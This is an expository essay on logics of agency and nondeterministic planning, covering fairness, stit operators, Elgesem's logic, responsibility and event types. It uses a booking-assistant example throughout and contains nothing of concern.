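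A strong cyclic plan reaches its goal only if the environment does not produce the bad outcome forever. The assumption that excludes this is called *fairness*, and it is easy to state too weakly. *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018) uses two coins to show that it is not enough for each outcome of an infinitely repeated action to occur infinitely often. An agent picks up both coins, flips the first and then the second, and starts again unless both land heads. If the results alternate between heads then tails, and tails then heads, each coin lands both ways infinitely often, but the agent never gets two heads.

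Their stronger version requires that if the agent performs an action infinitely often *in the same state*, every outcome the action can have in that state occurs infinitely often. In the coin example, the agent flips the second coin infinitely often after the first has landed heads, so the second must sometimes land heads too. D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that, among plans that prescribe one action in each state, the strong cyclic plans are exactly those that reach the goal whenever this assumption holds.

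*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) shows that, for a goal of reaching some state, this is also equivalent to success with probability one, provided that the plan needs only finite memory and every listed outcome has some fixed positive probability. The equivalence fails for goals about the order of events. In one of the paper's examples, a token moves between left, middle and right, and from the middle it can go either way. If the token always alternates sides, it satisfies the fairness assumption but never goes from left to middle and straight back to left. If it moved randomly, it would eventually do so with probability one. Aminof and colleagues also found published planning algorithms based on a confusion between the two assumptions.

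In the booking example, fairness means that if the assistant keeps retrying the refund, a call will eventually succeed. This is plausible if faults are brief and unrelated. If the customer's card has expired, however, every call will fail in the same way and the assumption is false. The assistant cannot tell which case it is in from failed calls alone, because fairness allows any finite number of failures. For the same reason, a strong cyclic plan does not guarantee the customer a refund by any particular time.

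Even with a fairness assumption, some goals can't be guaranteed together. No strong cyclic plan ensures both a log entry and a refund, because only cancel writes to the log, and any cancellation can end the booking without a refund. When no strategy can guarantee all the specifications, *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) looks for one that guarantees as many as possible. Without a fairness assumption, the assistant would cancel, since the log entry is the only one of the two it can guarantee. The paper also considers strategies that take advantage of how the environment has behaved so far, and these always do at least as well.

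### Is the uncertainty still there?

One can object that this method only moves the uncertainty into the list of reactions. Adding a parameter that states which outcome occurs makes any action with several outcomes deterministic, but the assistant is no better at predicting the refund. The closed-system assumption also now covers the environment's replies as well as the actions and facts. If the service can also end the booking and charge a fee, the axioms above omit that reaction, and proofs from them may not describe what happens. The list can be infinite, as in De Giacomo and Lespérance's example of an agent that can move forward any positive number of steps, but the writer still has to specify which reactions are possible.

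*A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions* instead treats the world as deterministic and attributes nondeterminism to the agent's limited awareness and perception. On this view, "refund fault" stands for something about the world that the assistant does not know. The difference matters when the assistant could find out by checking the service first. A model in which the environment picks its reaction only after the agent acts leaves out this possibility, so the writer has to add the service's condition to the facts and include an action for checking it.

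Naming the reactions makes the specification easier to write and use, although the objection is correct that it does not make anything more predictable. The writer still needs only one axiom per fact, and regression still works. The formulas separate the agent's choices from the environment's reactions, so one can ask whether some action works against every reaction. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) uses the same separation, with preconditions on both sides, to compute strategies that achieve as much as possible when success is not certain. An explicit list is also easier to correct, because someone who runs the booking service can read the three reactions and point out that a fourth is missing. That would be much harder if the specification contained only the guarantees derived from them.

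## Seeing to it that something is so

Some requirements specify a result but not how to achieve it. A company might want the booking assistant to see to it that the log contains the request, without caring how. The formulas used so far do not fit such requirements well, because they name actions but do not specify which one the assistant performs.

Stit ("sees to it that") formulas name an agent and a result but no event, and they are true only if the agent actually makes a choice that ensures the result. *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (Chellas, 1992) sets out Belnap and Perloff's thesis behind these formulas, that a sentence reports something an agent does exactly when one can paraphrase it as "the agent sees to it that ...". For example, "the assistant logs the request" becomes "the assistant sees to it that the log contains the request".

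### Histories and choices

Stit logics represent time as a tree of *moments*, each with one past but possibly several futures. A *history* is a maximal path through the tree, representing one complete possible course of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates the treatment of action by observing that an agent usually cannot select a single future but can rule some out by acting. So at each moment, each agent's options divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping groups called *choice cells*. By acting, the agent confines the course of events to one cell. Two histories that separate only later must be in the same cell now, since nobody can choose between them yet.

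In the booking example, let m be the moment when the assistant is in s0. If we ignore what happens after the next state, six histories pass through m, and we name them after their outcomes. The assistant has two choice cells, {c1, c2, c3} and {p1, p2, p3}. The first corresponds to cancelling and the second to phoning, but the language has no names for these actions.

A formula is true or false at a moment on a history, written m/h, because a statement about what happens next depends on which history is the actual one. Xφ means that φ is true in the next state on the current history, so Xl is true at m/c1 and false at m/p1. For an agent i, the main operators are:

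- □φ, "φ is settled", is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m.
- [i cstit]φ, the *Chellas stit*, is true at m/h if φ is true at m/h′ for every h′ in the same choice cell of i as h.
- [i dstit]φ, the *deliberative stit*, is true at m/h if [i cstit]φ is true there and φ is false at m/h″ for at least one history h″ through m.

The deliberative stit therefore adds the requirement that the result was avoidable. Given □, each stit operator is definable from the other:

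- [i dstit]φ ↔ [i cstit]φ ∧ ¬□φ
- [i cstit]φ ↔ [i dstit]φ ∨ □φ

(Herzig and colleagues print □¬φ at the end of the second definition. This is a misprint, since it would mean that an agent sees to anything that is settled to be false.)

Suppose that the assistant cancels, so that the actual history is c1, c2 or c3. The table shows what it then sees to.

| Result | True on all cancel histories? | Settled? | Chellas stit | Deliberative stit |
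|---|---|---|---|---|
| X¬(b ∧ r): not both booking and refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xl: the log contains the request | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| X¬b: the booking has ended | No (c3) | No | No | No |
| Xr: the service has paid the refund | No (c2, c3) | No | No | No |

Only the deliberative stit distinguishes the first two rows, because phoning would also have ensured X¬(b ∧ r), but not Xl. By phoning, the assistant would deliberatively see to it that exactly one of b and r is true, because c2 shows that this outcome was avoidable.

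Under Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the *achievement stit*, an agent has seen to φ if an earlier choice by the agent ensured that φ would be true now, and φ could have been false now if the agent had chosen otherwise. Once the assistant has cancelled, it has seen to l. John Horty and Belnap simplified this in *The deliberative stit* by moving the choice to the present moment.

Both operators can also express *refraining*, which is seeing to it that one does not see to something. For example, an assistant that phones refrains from seeing to Xl. Refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, but for the achievement stit this holds only if no agent makes infinitely many real choices in a finite time.

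Despite its name, the deliberative stit does not require deliberation. Its truth conditions include neither intention nor awareness, so they apply equally to a person, a reflex and a simple device. Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, quotes Risto Hilpinen's remark that "seeing to it" usually suggests an intentional act, while "bringing it about" also covers accidental consequences.

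### Elgesem's "brings it about"

A second family of logics, which goes back to Stig Kanger and Ingmar Pörn, uses an operator for "agent i brings it about that φ", written Eᵢφ, and often another for "i is able to bring it about that φ", written Cᵢφ. Dag Elgesem gave the two operators a common semantics in the 1990s. It has no tree of moments. Instead, each agent i has a *selection function* fᵢ, which takes a world w and a set of worlds X (the worlds in which some goal is achieved) and returns the worlds in which i exercises the ability it has in w to bring about X. If X is the set of worlds in which φ is true, then:

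- Cᵢφ is true in w if fᵢ(w, X) is not empty.
- Eᵢφ is true in w if w itself is in fᵢ(w, X).

An ability can exist without being exercised, as with a lion in a zoo that can catch a zebra. Elgesem imposes three conditions on the function:

- fᵢ(w, X) ⊆ X: wherever the agent exercises the ability, the goal is achieved.
- fᵢ(w, X) ∩ fᵢ(w, Y) ⊆ fᵢ(w, X ∩ Y): exercising two abilities together brings about both goals together.
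- fᵢ(w, W) = ∅: nobody can bring about what is true in every world.

Governatori and Rotolo (2005), in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability*, found that Elgesem's axioms were incomplete. Under the first condition, fᵢ(w, ∅) must be empty, so ¬Cᵢ⊥ is valid, meaning that nobody is able to bring about the impossible. Elgesem's axioms do not prove this formula, but adding it as an axiom makes the system complete.

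Elgesem's conditions do not require the agent's choice to ensure the goal. If the six outcomes of the booking example are treated as worlds, ¬(b ∧ r) is true in all of them, so the assistant cannot bring it about, as with the deliberative stit. But a selection function may count c1 as a world in which the assistant exercises an ability to obtain the refund, even though cancelling could also have led to c2 or c3. According to Governatori and Rotolo, this fits Elgesem's view that an agent's actions are causally necessary for the result but not sufficient, since the circumstances must also be favourable.

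However, the semantics doesn't explain why c1 should count. In a stit model, the assistant's options and their outcomes determine what it sees to, but in Elgesem's model the writer must supply the selection function. Much of the detail in that function also has no effect on which formulas are true. *Shallow Models for Non-Iterative Modal Logics* (2008) points out that all that matters about fᵢ(w, X) is whether it is empty and whether it contains w.

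### Where the logics agree and disagree

Let "does" stand for any of these operators. The logics share four principles, and they differ on two others.

| Principle | Chellas stit | Deliberative stit | Elgesem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: if i does φ, then φ is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aggregation: if i does φ and does ψ, then i does φ ∧ ψ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doing implies being able | Yes | Yes | Yes |
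| Equivalents: if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then doing one is doing the other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents do every tautology | Yes | No | No |
| Monotony: if i does φ ∧ ψ, then i does φ | Yes | No | No |

Aggregation assumes that the two actions are simultaneous. The principle that doing something implies being able to do it uses a weak notion of ability. As *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) notes, even doing something by accident shows this kind of ability, and it doesn't follow that the agent could do it again.

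One dispute is whether agents see to tautologies such as 2 + 2 = 4. With the Chellas stit, every agent sees to every tautology, and more generally to whatever is settled, since □φ → [i cstit]φ is valid. Herzig and colleagues describe Chellas as a strong advocate of this principle. It held for the operator he proposed in 1969, but in 1992 he wrote that he now found it objectionable to hold agents accountable for what must be the case. By contrast, *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (2015) lists among the core principles of agency that an agent cannot bring about a tautology. Governatori and Rotolo quote Anthony Kenny's example that the President of the United States has the power to destroy Moscow, but not the power to bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed.

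Anyone who agrees with Kenny must also give up monotony. Suppose an agent does φ. Since φ is logically equivalent to φ ∧ ⊤, the agent also does φ ∧ ⊤, by the principle of equivalents. Monotony would then imply that it does the tautology ⊤. So if agents never do tautologies and monotony holds, no agent ever does anything. Monotony fails in the booking example. By cancelling, the assistant deliberatively sees to X(l ∧ ¬(b ∧ r)), because phoning would have made l false. But it does not deliberatively see to X¬(b ∧ r), because that part was settled.

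For a specification, the Chellas stit is usually more convenient. Someone who relies on the assistant wants to know everything that will be true after its choice, including what was settled anyway, and to infer whatever follows from it. The deliberative stit suits questions about credit and blame. Each can be defined in terms of the other, so a specification can use both.

### The independence of agents

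Stit logics normally assume that simultaneous choices are *independent*, meaning that if we pick any one choice cell for each agent, at least one history lies in all the cells picked. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) expresses this as the requirement that nobody's choices can deprive anyone else of a choice. If we count the booking service as a second agent, its cells are {c1, p1} for normal, {c2, p2} for a refund fault and {c3, p3} for system down. Each of these cells shares exactly one history with each of the assistant's cells, so the two agents are independent.

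In *Combinations of Stit and Actions*, Xu uses rock, paper, scissors to motivate the assumption that agents' choices are independent, since each player can throw any of the three signs whatever the other throws. *In the realm of agents*, by Belnap and Perloff, also requires independence, on the grounds that one agent's choice can affect another's options only if it comes earlier.

The assumption has a surprising consequence. Suppose that [i cstit][j cstit]φ is true at m/h, where i and j are different agents. Then φ was settled:

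1. Let h′ be any history through m. It lies in some choice cell K of j.
2. By independence, some history h″ lies both in K and in the cell that i has chosen.
3. Since h″ is in i's chosen cell, [j cstit]φ is true at m/h″.
4. So φ is true at every history in K, including h′.
5. Since h′ could be any history through m, □φ is true.

The result is even stronger for the deliberative stit, where [i dstit][j dstit]φ can never be true because φ would have to be both settled and avoidable. In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) use the result to remove the need for a separate "settled" symbol, since □φ is equivalent to [i cstit][j cstit]φ when there are at least two agents. They also show that, for formulas without operators such as X, deciding satisfiability is NP-complete with one agent, as in ordinary propositional logic, but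 NEXPTIME-complete with several.

Yet people often make others do things. Suppose that the assistant always cancels when the customer tells it to. If the instruction and the response occur at a single moment, no history combines the instruction with a phone call, which violates independence. A model that respects independence needs two moments. At the first, the customer decides whether to give the instruction. At the second, an assistant that has received it has only one choice cell. By giving the instruction, the customer deliberatively sees to it that the log will contain the request. The assistant does not, because the log entry is already settled when it acts. This seems right if the assistant responds automatically, but odd if it considers each instruction and never refuses. If it could refuse, the customer would not ensure the log entry, however persuasive the instruction was. Stit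 logic can therefore describe one agent leaving another with no alternative, but not one agent influencing what another chooses.

In Elgesem's logic, EᵢEⱼφ (i brings it about that j brings about φ) can be true without φ being settled, but logicians disagree about whether i then also brings about φ. Chellas accepted that i does, in line with the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. Filipe Santos and colleagues reserve E for direct action and conclude that i does not. Elgesem accepted neither principle.

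In *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, Sergot (2021) questions whether independence should be a general requirement. In one of his examples, two agents a and b are in a room and at most one can move to the next room at a time, so the possible outcomes are that neither moves, only a moves, or only b moves. Independence fails because there is no history in which both move. If a moves, a deliberatively sees to it that b stays, and even that b sees to it that b stays.

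Herzig and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which two people want to go through a narrow door. They suggest that independence is plausible for choosing or trying but less so for acting, since both people can try to go through even though they cannot both succeed. We can likewise redescribe the room example so that each agent chooses whether to try to leave, and they block each other if both try. All four combinations of choices are then possible, so independence holds. By trying, a still ensures that b stays. But a no longer makes b see to it that b stays, because b might have tried too, and b's trying does not ensure that b stays.

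The redescription restores independence, but it changes the answer to a question about agency. Sergot objects that people often treat sequential actions as simultaneous for convenience, and that independence is then unwanted. Assuming independence seems reasonable when a model defines choices by what each agent can decide by itself and puts reactions at later moments. Imposing it on a less detailed model would rule out the model rather than correct it.

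### Guaranteeing and causing

An agent can see to it that φ without causing φ, if causing something means making a difference to whether it happens. In one of Sergot's tests, a bomb detonates if either of two agents pushes a button, and both push at the same time. Each agent deliberatively sees to the detonation, since each push was enough and the detonation was avoidable. But the bomb would have gone off even if only one of them had pushed, so neither agent caused the detonation in this sense.

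One could reply that making a difference is the wrong test. In law, the "NESS" test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Each push passes, since it suffices by itself. Sergot also defines a stronger operator, under which an agent sees to a result only if the other agents did not together ensure it. Neither agent meets this condition, so nobody would be responsible for the explosion. The NESS conclusion that each push is a cause is more plausible here, and it agrees with the deliberative stit.

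The causal reading faces a harder case when an agent ensures a result that it plainly does not cause. Suppose a person on top of a high building may jump, which would be fatal, and an onlooker may scream, but only if the person jumps. There are three possible histories: jump and scream, jump without a scream, and neither. If we treat the two choices as simultaneous, the onlooker's cell for screaming contains only the first history. The person dies in that history but survives in the third, so the onlooker deliberatively sees to the death by screaming. Sergot points out that we would get the same model if the onlooker were a sniper who can shoot only at a falling target. No stit formula can distinguish the two cases, because the model does not represent causal dependence between events.

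This model violates independence, because screaming cannot be combined with not jumping. If we put the scream at a later moment than the jump, the death is already settled when the onlooker chooses, and the false verdict disappears. So although Sergot criticizes independence, his own example is a reason to want it when using stit formulas to assign responsibility. He concludes that his definitions of responsibility work as intended when the agents' actions are causally independent.

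Causing a result does not require ensuring it either. Suppose someone throws a vase out of a window and it breaks. The thrower surely broke it, but did not see to it that it broke, because the vase could have survived the throw. Similarly, suppose the booking assistant cancels during a refund fault, which leads to c2. The cancellation ended the booking, and the staff would have left it active if the assistant had phoned instead. But the assistant did not ensure that the booking would end, because the system could have been down.

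A weaker condition would be that φ is true and might have been false if the agent had acted differently. Pörn mentioned this condition, but Sergot considers it too weak. It would make the assistant responsible for an outage of the booking system, since the system is down and might have been up if the assistant had phoned.

Under Sergot's alternative, an agent is responsible for φ if φ is true and, with all the other agents' choices held fixed, the agent had an option that would have ensured ¬φ. For groups, he also requires that no smaller group meet this condition. The thrower passes this test because the vase would have stayed intact if nobody had thrown it. With the service as a second agent, the assistant in c2 passes too, because phoning would have kept the booking active given the refund fault.

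This verdict depends on how we model the booking example. If the service's condition is a matter of chance and not an agent's choice, there is nothing to hold fixed, so phoning would not have ensured that the booking stayed active, and the assistant is not responsible for ending it. Treating nature as an agent can therefore change who counts as having caused something. The assistant's list of options matters too. In c1, the service pays the refund because it received the cancellation request, but under Sergot's definition the assistant is not responsible for the refund, since phoning would also have led to one. The assistant would be responsible if it had a third option, to do nothing.

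Streit, in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, compares Sergot's definition, which holds the others' choices fixed, with one that requires the agent to have had an option that would have prevented the result whatever the others did. He argues that the second is more appropriate if the agent does not know what the others will do. He also gives a case that neither definition covers. Alice and Bob must both shoot at an innocent person, and each can secretly load a blank. One bullet might kill, and two certainly will. Both load bullets, and the victim dies. Neither ensured the death alone, since the other might have loaded a blank. Nor could either have ensured the victim's survival, even given the other's choice, because one bullet might still have killed. Yet both seem at least partly responsible. Each could have made the death less likely, which only a logic with probabilities can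 express.

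## Doing one thing by performing an event of a certain kind

A full description of what the booking assistant does names the agent, the event and the result, as in "the assistant gets the request into the log by cancelling". Dynamic logic leaves out the agent. Stit logic leaves out the event, and its models usually have no category of actions or events, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

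One remedy is to attach the agent's name to the event. Herzig and colleagues describe a version of PDL, common in AI, in which every simple event has the form i:α, "agent i does α". But Broersen objects that such labels do not explain how the actions of different agents are related. For example, three formulas could describe what is true after agent 1 closes a door, after agent 2 closes it, and after they close it together. All three concern the same type of event, so one would expect them to be logically connected, but in dynamic logic their labels are unrelated. Segerberg, Xu and Broersen each proposed a closer connection between agents and events.

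### Naming events by their results

In *Outline of a Logic of Action*, Segerberg builds event types out of conditions. The term δᵢφ stands for agent i bringing it about that φ, and εφ for φ coming about, whoever is responsible. The only other event terms put one event after another, as in PDL. We can call these event types *result-like*, because they classify an event by the condition in which it ends. Cancel and phone are *call-like*, because they classify an event by what the agent does, such as sending a request or making a phone call.

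Three operators turn an event type into a statement about what is happening:

- doesᵢ(α): agent i does an event of type α.
- realsᵢ(α): agent i realizes an event of type α.
- occs(α): an event of type α occurs.

Each also has a past-tense version, such as realledᵢ(α) for "agent i just realized an event of type α". An action in the model consists of an agent, an event type and a path of states. The path is one way for the agent to perform an event of that type. Whether a statement is true depends on the current state, the path that led to it and one complete path into the future. The statement realsᵢ(α) is true if the future path begins with one of i's events of type α. For doesᵢ(α), the path must also follow one of i's ways of performing such an event, so doing implies realizing, but not the other way round.

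The dynamic operator can be defined in this language. [α]φ is true if, on every possible future that begins with an event of type α, φ is true as soon as that event ends. Broersen considers this definition correct.

In Segerberg's terms, i brings about ψ by bringing about φ if every event of i's bringing about φ ends with ψ true, which is written [δᵢφ]ψ. According to Herzig and colleagues, Segerberg argued that this relation is transitive. For example, if the assistant gets the request logged by sending it, and makes an audit possible by getting it logged, then it makes an audit possible by sending the request. In PDL, transitivity has to be added as an axiom. It does not follow from the truth conditions, because δᵢφ and δᵢψ are simple events whose relations can be chosen separately.

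Broersen first objects that Segerberg does not explain the difference between doing and realizing. The distinction is meant to cover agents who are part of an activity without really contributing to it, but then it is unclear what connects them to the activity. Stit logic supplies a connection, since an agent that does not ensure φ may still have played a part in it by refraining from ensuring ¬φ.

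Indeterminism also has no clear place in the theory. Segerberg treats the different ways of performing an event as procedures that the agent can choose from. If the paths from s0 to c1, c2 and c3 were the assistant's ways of cancelling, it could choose the one with the refund. But it can't, because the condition of the service determines which path occurs.

The remaining difficulties concern the stit operator [i cstit]φ, which Segerberg defines as realledᵢ(δᵢφ). This is true if i has just realized an event of some type that guarantees φ, no matter how i performed it. Broersen asks why the definition uses "realized" and not "done", a question that is hard to answer without an account of how the two differ. He also shows that, unlike the agency operators in the previous section, this one does not satisfy aggregation, so an agent can see to φ and see to ψ without seeing to φ ∧ ψ.

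Suppose the assistant sends the booking service a single message, a cancellation request with a copy to the customer. All cancellation requests enter the log. The message is also a notice to the customer, and all such notices inform the customer. But some cancellation requests have no copy to the customer, and some notices don't enter the log. By Segerberg's definition, the assistant sees to it that the request is in the log, because of the first event type, and sees to it that the customer is informed, because of the second. Unless the model has a narrower type that guarantees both results, the assistant does not see to both together. One could add a type for messages that are both requests and notices, but the same problem would arise with the next pair of types. The problem cannot arise in stit logic, because both results are true throughout one choice cell.

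Finally, in stit logic, an agent sees to it that φ by ensuring φ whatever the environment and the other agents do. Segerberg's definition requires φ to be true at the end of every event of a certain type, and nothing in his models makes the two requirements equivalent. In the basic theory only one agent can act at a time, so one cannot ask whether an agent's action can prevent another agent's simultaneous action. Segerberg considers an extension in which groups have ways of performing events, and Broersen takes up a related idea in his own theory.

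Segerberg and Broersen also disagree about complex events. Segerberg suggests that an agent does "α then γ, or β then γ" if what actually happens is one of the two. Broersen thinks that an agent who takes the α branch does an event of this complex type only if γ would also have been possible after β. Suppose the assistant waits and then phones, and the event type is "cancel or wait, then phone". If the assistant had cancelled while the service was normal, the booking would have ended and there would have been nothing to phone about, so by Broersen's condition it did not do an event of this type. His condition seems right if the complex event is a plan that the agent is following, since the plan would have failed on the other branch. Segerberg's condition fits a report of what happened, since it is true that the assistant "cancelled or waited, and then phoned".

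### Naming a particular action

Xu adds particular actions to stit logic. The formula [i, e]φ means "by doing e, i sees to it that φ", where e is a particular action rather than a type of action.

In the underlying theory of events, a *transition* pairs a past in the tree of moments with some part of the tree that lies after it. An event is a non-empty set of transitions that occurs at most once in any history. It is a set because the same event can turn out in different ways. For example, the assistant's cancellation at moment m is the set of three transitions from m to c1, c2 and c3, and each history contains at most one of them. The transitions in an event may start at different moments, provided they are on different histories, so we can say that the same cancellation might have happened a minute later.

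Actions are events that satisfy five postulates:

1. Every action is an event, so it never occurs twice on one history. If somebody knocks three times, we can count three actions or treat the whole series as one, but no single action repeats.
2. Every action is associated with an agent.
3. Every action consists of immediate transitions, with no moments in between. In a study of a chess game, moving a knight is a single action, although the player lifts the piece, carries it and puts it down.
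4. Two different actions of the same agent never occur at the same moment on the same history.
5. If different agents are free to act at the same moment, any combination of their available actions, including doing none of them, occurs on some history.

One action can have several descriptions, which is how Xu defends the fourth postulate against the objection that people often do several things at once. Suppose John knocks gently on a door three times. Amy says that he knocked, Bob says that he knocked three times, and Cathy says that he knocked gently, but all three are describing the same action. If John had instead knocked violently three times, Amy's and Bob's descriptions would still have been true, but it would have been a different action, on a different history.

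The last two postulates imply that a *free* action, one that occurs on some but not all of the histories through a moment, belongs to only one agent. Suppose e were a free action of both i and j. By the fifth postulate, i would do e on some history while j does something else or nothing. But e is also j's action, so j would also be doing e on that history, which the fourth postulate rules out. Two people who close a heavy door together therefore cannot share a single free action in this theory.

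[i, e]φ is true at a moment on a history if:

- e is an action of i that occurs at that moment on that history, and
- φ is true there on every history on which e occurs at that moment.

A deliberative version also requires that φ was avoidable. In both versions, [i, e]φ is equivalent to [i, e]⊤ together with the corresponding stit formula, so i sees to φ by doing e exactly when i does e and i sees to φ.

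This equivalence shows that "by" adds little here. An agent performs only one action at a moment, and that action contains everything the agent does then, so the agent sees to every result by that action. Suppose that John knocks gently three times, and his gentle knocking ensures that a baby in the house stays asleep. We would say that he ensured this by knocking gently and not by knocking three times. The formula [i, e]φ cannot express the difference, because both descriptions apply to e.

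Xu therefore adds sets of actions, written π, which can serve as event types. He does not claim to know what makes actions belong to one type, beyond being similar in some respect. The formula [i, π]φ is true if i is doing some action e in π and φ is true on every history on which e occurs. The guarantee comes from the particular action, as one of Xu's examples shows. Amy can help either Bob or Cathy, but not both. Bob and Cathy will both be happy if she helps Cathy, but not if she helps Bob. Suppose she helps Cathy. Then Amy, by helping someone, sees to it that both will be happy, even though not every event of the type "helping someone" has that result, since she might have helped Bob.

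The system for particular actions has the axiom [i, e]φ → □([i, e]⊤ → [i, e]φ), so if e ensures φ at a moment on one history, it ensures φ on every history through that moment on which e occurs. The system for sets of actions omits this axiom, and Amy's case is a counterexample to the corresponding formula. Xu reports completeness results but leaves open how hard it is to compute with these logics.

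A formula that mentions a type of action but guarantees a result only for the particular action performed can mislead readers of a specification. Someone who reads that the assistant obtained a refund by contacting the service might expect the next contact to produce a refund too. The operator [a] avoids this problem because it covers every event of type a.

### Event types as labels on transitions

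Broersen reverses Segerberg's approach by starting from agents' choices and adding event types as labels. His logic, XSTIT.ET, extends the stit logic XSTIT, in which choices take effect in the next state. A label describes a transition between successive states. One transition can have several labels, and transitions at different times and by different agents can have the same label.

Let T(s, t) be the set of labels on the transition from state s to state t. Let E(s, h, A) be the set of next states left open by the choice that a group of agents A makes in s on history h. The models satisfy these conditions, among others:

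- The actual next state on h is always in E(s, h, A).
- A larger group leaves open the same next states or fewer, and the empty group leaves all of them open.
- All the agents together, written Ags, leave open exactly one next state.
- Separate groups choose independently.

There are two operators for groups, and each is true in s on h under the following condition:

- [A xstit]φ, "A sees to it that φ in the next state": φ is true in every state in E(s, h, A), on every history through that state.
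- [A perf a], "A performs an event of type a": the label a is in T(s, t) for every t in E(s, h, A).

For a single agent, [A xstit]φ means the same as the Chellas stit applied to Xφ. Under the second operator, an agent likewise performs an event of type a only if its choice ensures that an event of that type occurs, whatever the other agents do.

Under these operators, if agent 1 performs a closing of the door, then so does any group that includes agent 1, because adding agents to a group never makes more states possible. The reverse does not hold. If the door takes two agents to move, they perform the closing together and neither performs it alone.

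For all agents together, [Ags perf a] means simply that the next transition is labelled a, since only one next state is left open. The dynamic operator can then be defined as:

[a]φ := □([Ags perf a] → Xφ)

That is, on every history still possible, if an event of type a occurs next, then φ is true after it.

The formula [A perf a] ∧ [a]φ → [A xstit]φ connects the two families of logic. If A performs an event of type a, and φ is true after every event of that type, then A sees to it that φ. To derive the formula, suppose both conditions before the arrow are true in s on h. Take any state t in E(s, h, A) and any history h′ through t.

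1. Since [A perf a] is true, the transition from s to t is labelled a.
2. States have only one past, so h′ passes through s immediately before t. The next state after s on h′ is therefore t.
3. All the agents together leave open only the actual next state, so [Ags perf a] is true in s on h′.
4. Since [a]φ is true, [Ags perf a] → Xφ is true on every history through s, including h′. So Xφ is true in s on h′, and φ is true in t on h′.
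5. Since t and h′ were arbitrary, [A xstit]φ is true in s on h.

Broersen gives axioms for the logic but only conjectures that they are complete. He considers this nearly obvious, because event types have no internal structure in this language. For the same reason, the language has no loops, although nesting can describe a fixed sequence of events, as in [cancel][phone]φ. The derivation above uses only the truth conditions, so it does not depend on completeness.

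*Causal Agency and Responsibility* proves completeness for a similar logic, with a formula for an agent's doing an action of a given type as well as operators for "settled" and "next". But in that logic each agent performs exactly one of its listed action types at a time, so an agent's single movement cannot count as both closing a door and making noise.

Requiring all the agents together to determine the next state is a strong condition. In the booking example, the assistant's choice leaves three next states open, so the model needs a second agent to determine which one follows. The service can be that agent if people run it. If the service's condition depends on chance, the second agent would have to be nature, which Broersen finds problematic because it seems natural to demand that nature has no genuine choices. But without the requirement, [Ags perf a] would no longer mean that an event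 of type a occurs, because it would leave out events that occur by luck. [a]φ would then not cover those events either.

The axioms also imply that if one agent can perform a and another can perform b, both can happen at once. This seems wrong when a is opening a door and b is closing it. Broersen replies that we attribute such abilities to people only under normal circumstances, which do not include somebody else pushing from the other side. That fairly describes the everyday word "can", but the formula for being able to perform a has no exception for abnormal circumstances. It requires a possible choice that makes every outcome an opening of the door. If somebody else can hold the door shut, the agent has no such choice, and the implication does not apply. The agent and the person on the other side can each still perform an event of the type "pushing the door", and they can do so at the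 same time.

### The dynamic logic of agency

In *A dynamic logic of agency I*, Herzig and Lorini instead reconstruct stit logic within a dynamic logic. They combine the operator □ with an operator for what an agent actually does. In the notation of Herzig and colleagues, the formula Happ(i:α)φ means that, on the current history, i performs α and φ is true afterwards.

This formula does not imply that i ensured φ. If the assistant cancels while the service is normal, Happ(assistant:cancel)r is true, although cancelling might have led to no refund. Whatever is true after one agent's action is also true after every simultaneous action, because they all lead to the same next state. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) describes a version of the operator as meaning that an agent ensures φ by performing an action of type α. That reading seems too strong without □. With it,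 □(Happ(i:α)⊤ → Happ(i:α)φ) means that φ follows on every possible history on which i does α.

The logic can define the powers of agents and groups from simpler operators, while other logics take them as basic. Its main limitation, according to Broersen, is that an agent can do only one type of action at a time. The logic in *Causal Agency and Responsibility* has the same restriction. According to that paper's notes, the dynamic logic of agency can be translated into part of the paper's logic, and vice versa.

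### Sending a request and ending a booking

To apply XSTIT.ET to the booking example, we count the service as a second agent and label the six transitions from s0 with event types. The event type "cancel" means "sending a cancellation request", so it labels the transitions to c1, c2 and c3. The event type *end* means "ending the booking", so it labels the transitions after which b is false, those to c1, c2, p1 and p3.

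Suppose the assistant sends a request while the service is normal, so the actual next state is c1. The assistant's choice allows c1, c2 or c3 as the next state. All three transitions are labelled cancel, so [assistant perf cancel] is true. The booking stays active when the system is down, so the transition to c3 is not labelled end, and [assistant perf end] is false. The booking ends, and an event of the type "ending the booking" occurs, but the assistant does not perform it.

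Since [cancel]l is true, the connecting formula implies that the assistant sees to it that the log contains the request. The formula [end]¬b is also true, by the definition of the event type end. But we cannot infer that the assistant sees to it that the booking ends, because the assistant does not perform an event of that type.

The next table compares four event types. "Contacting the service" covers both sending a request and phoning.

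| Event type | Transitions | True after every such event | Does the assistant perform it by sending a request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting the service | All six | Not both booking and refund | Yes |
| Sending a cancellation request | c1, c2, c3 | The same, and a log entry | Yes |
| Sending a request while the service is normal | c1 | A log entry and a refund, and no booking | No |
| Ending the booking | c1, c2, p1, p3 | No booking | No |

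If every event of type a′ is also of type a, then [a]φ implies [a′]φ, and [A perf a′] implies [A perf a]. A narrower event type guarantees at least as much, but it is at least as hard to perform. A strong guarantee about an event type is therefore of little use to the customer if the assistant can't ensure that an event of that type occurs. The most informative guarantee comes from the narrowest type that the assistant performs. In this example, that type is sending a cancellation request, because its three transitions are exactly those that the assistant's choice leaves possible.

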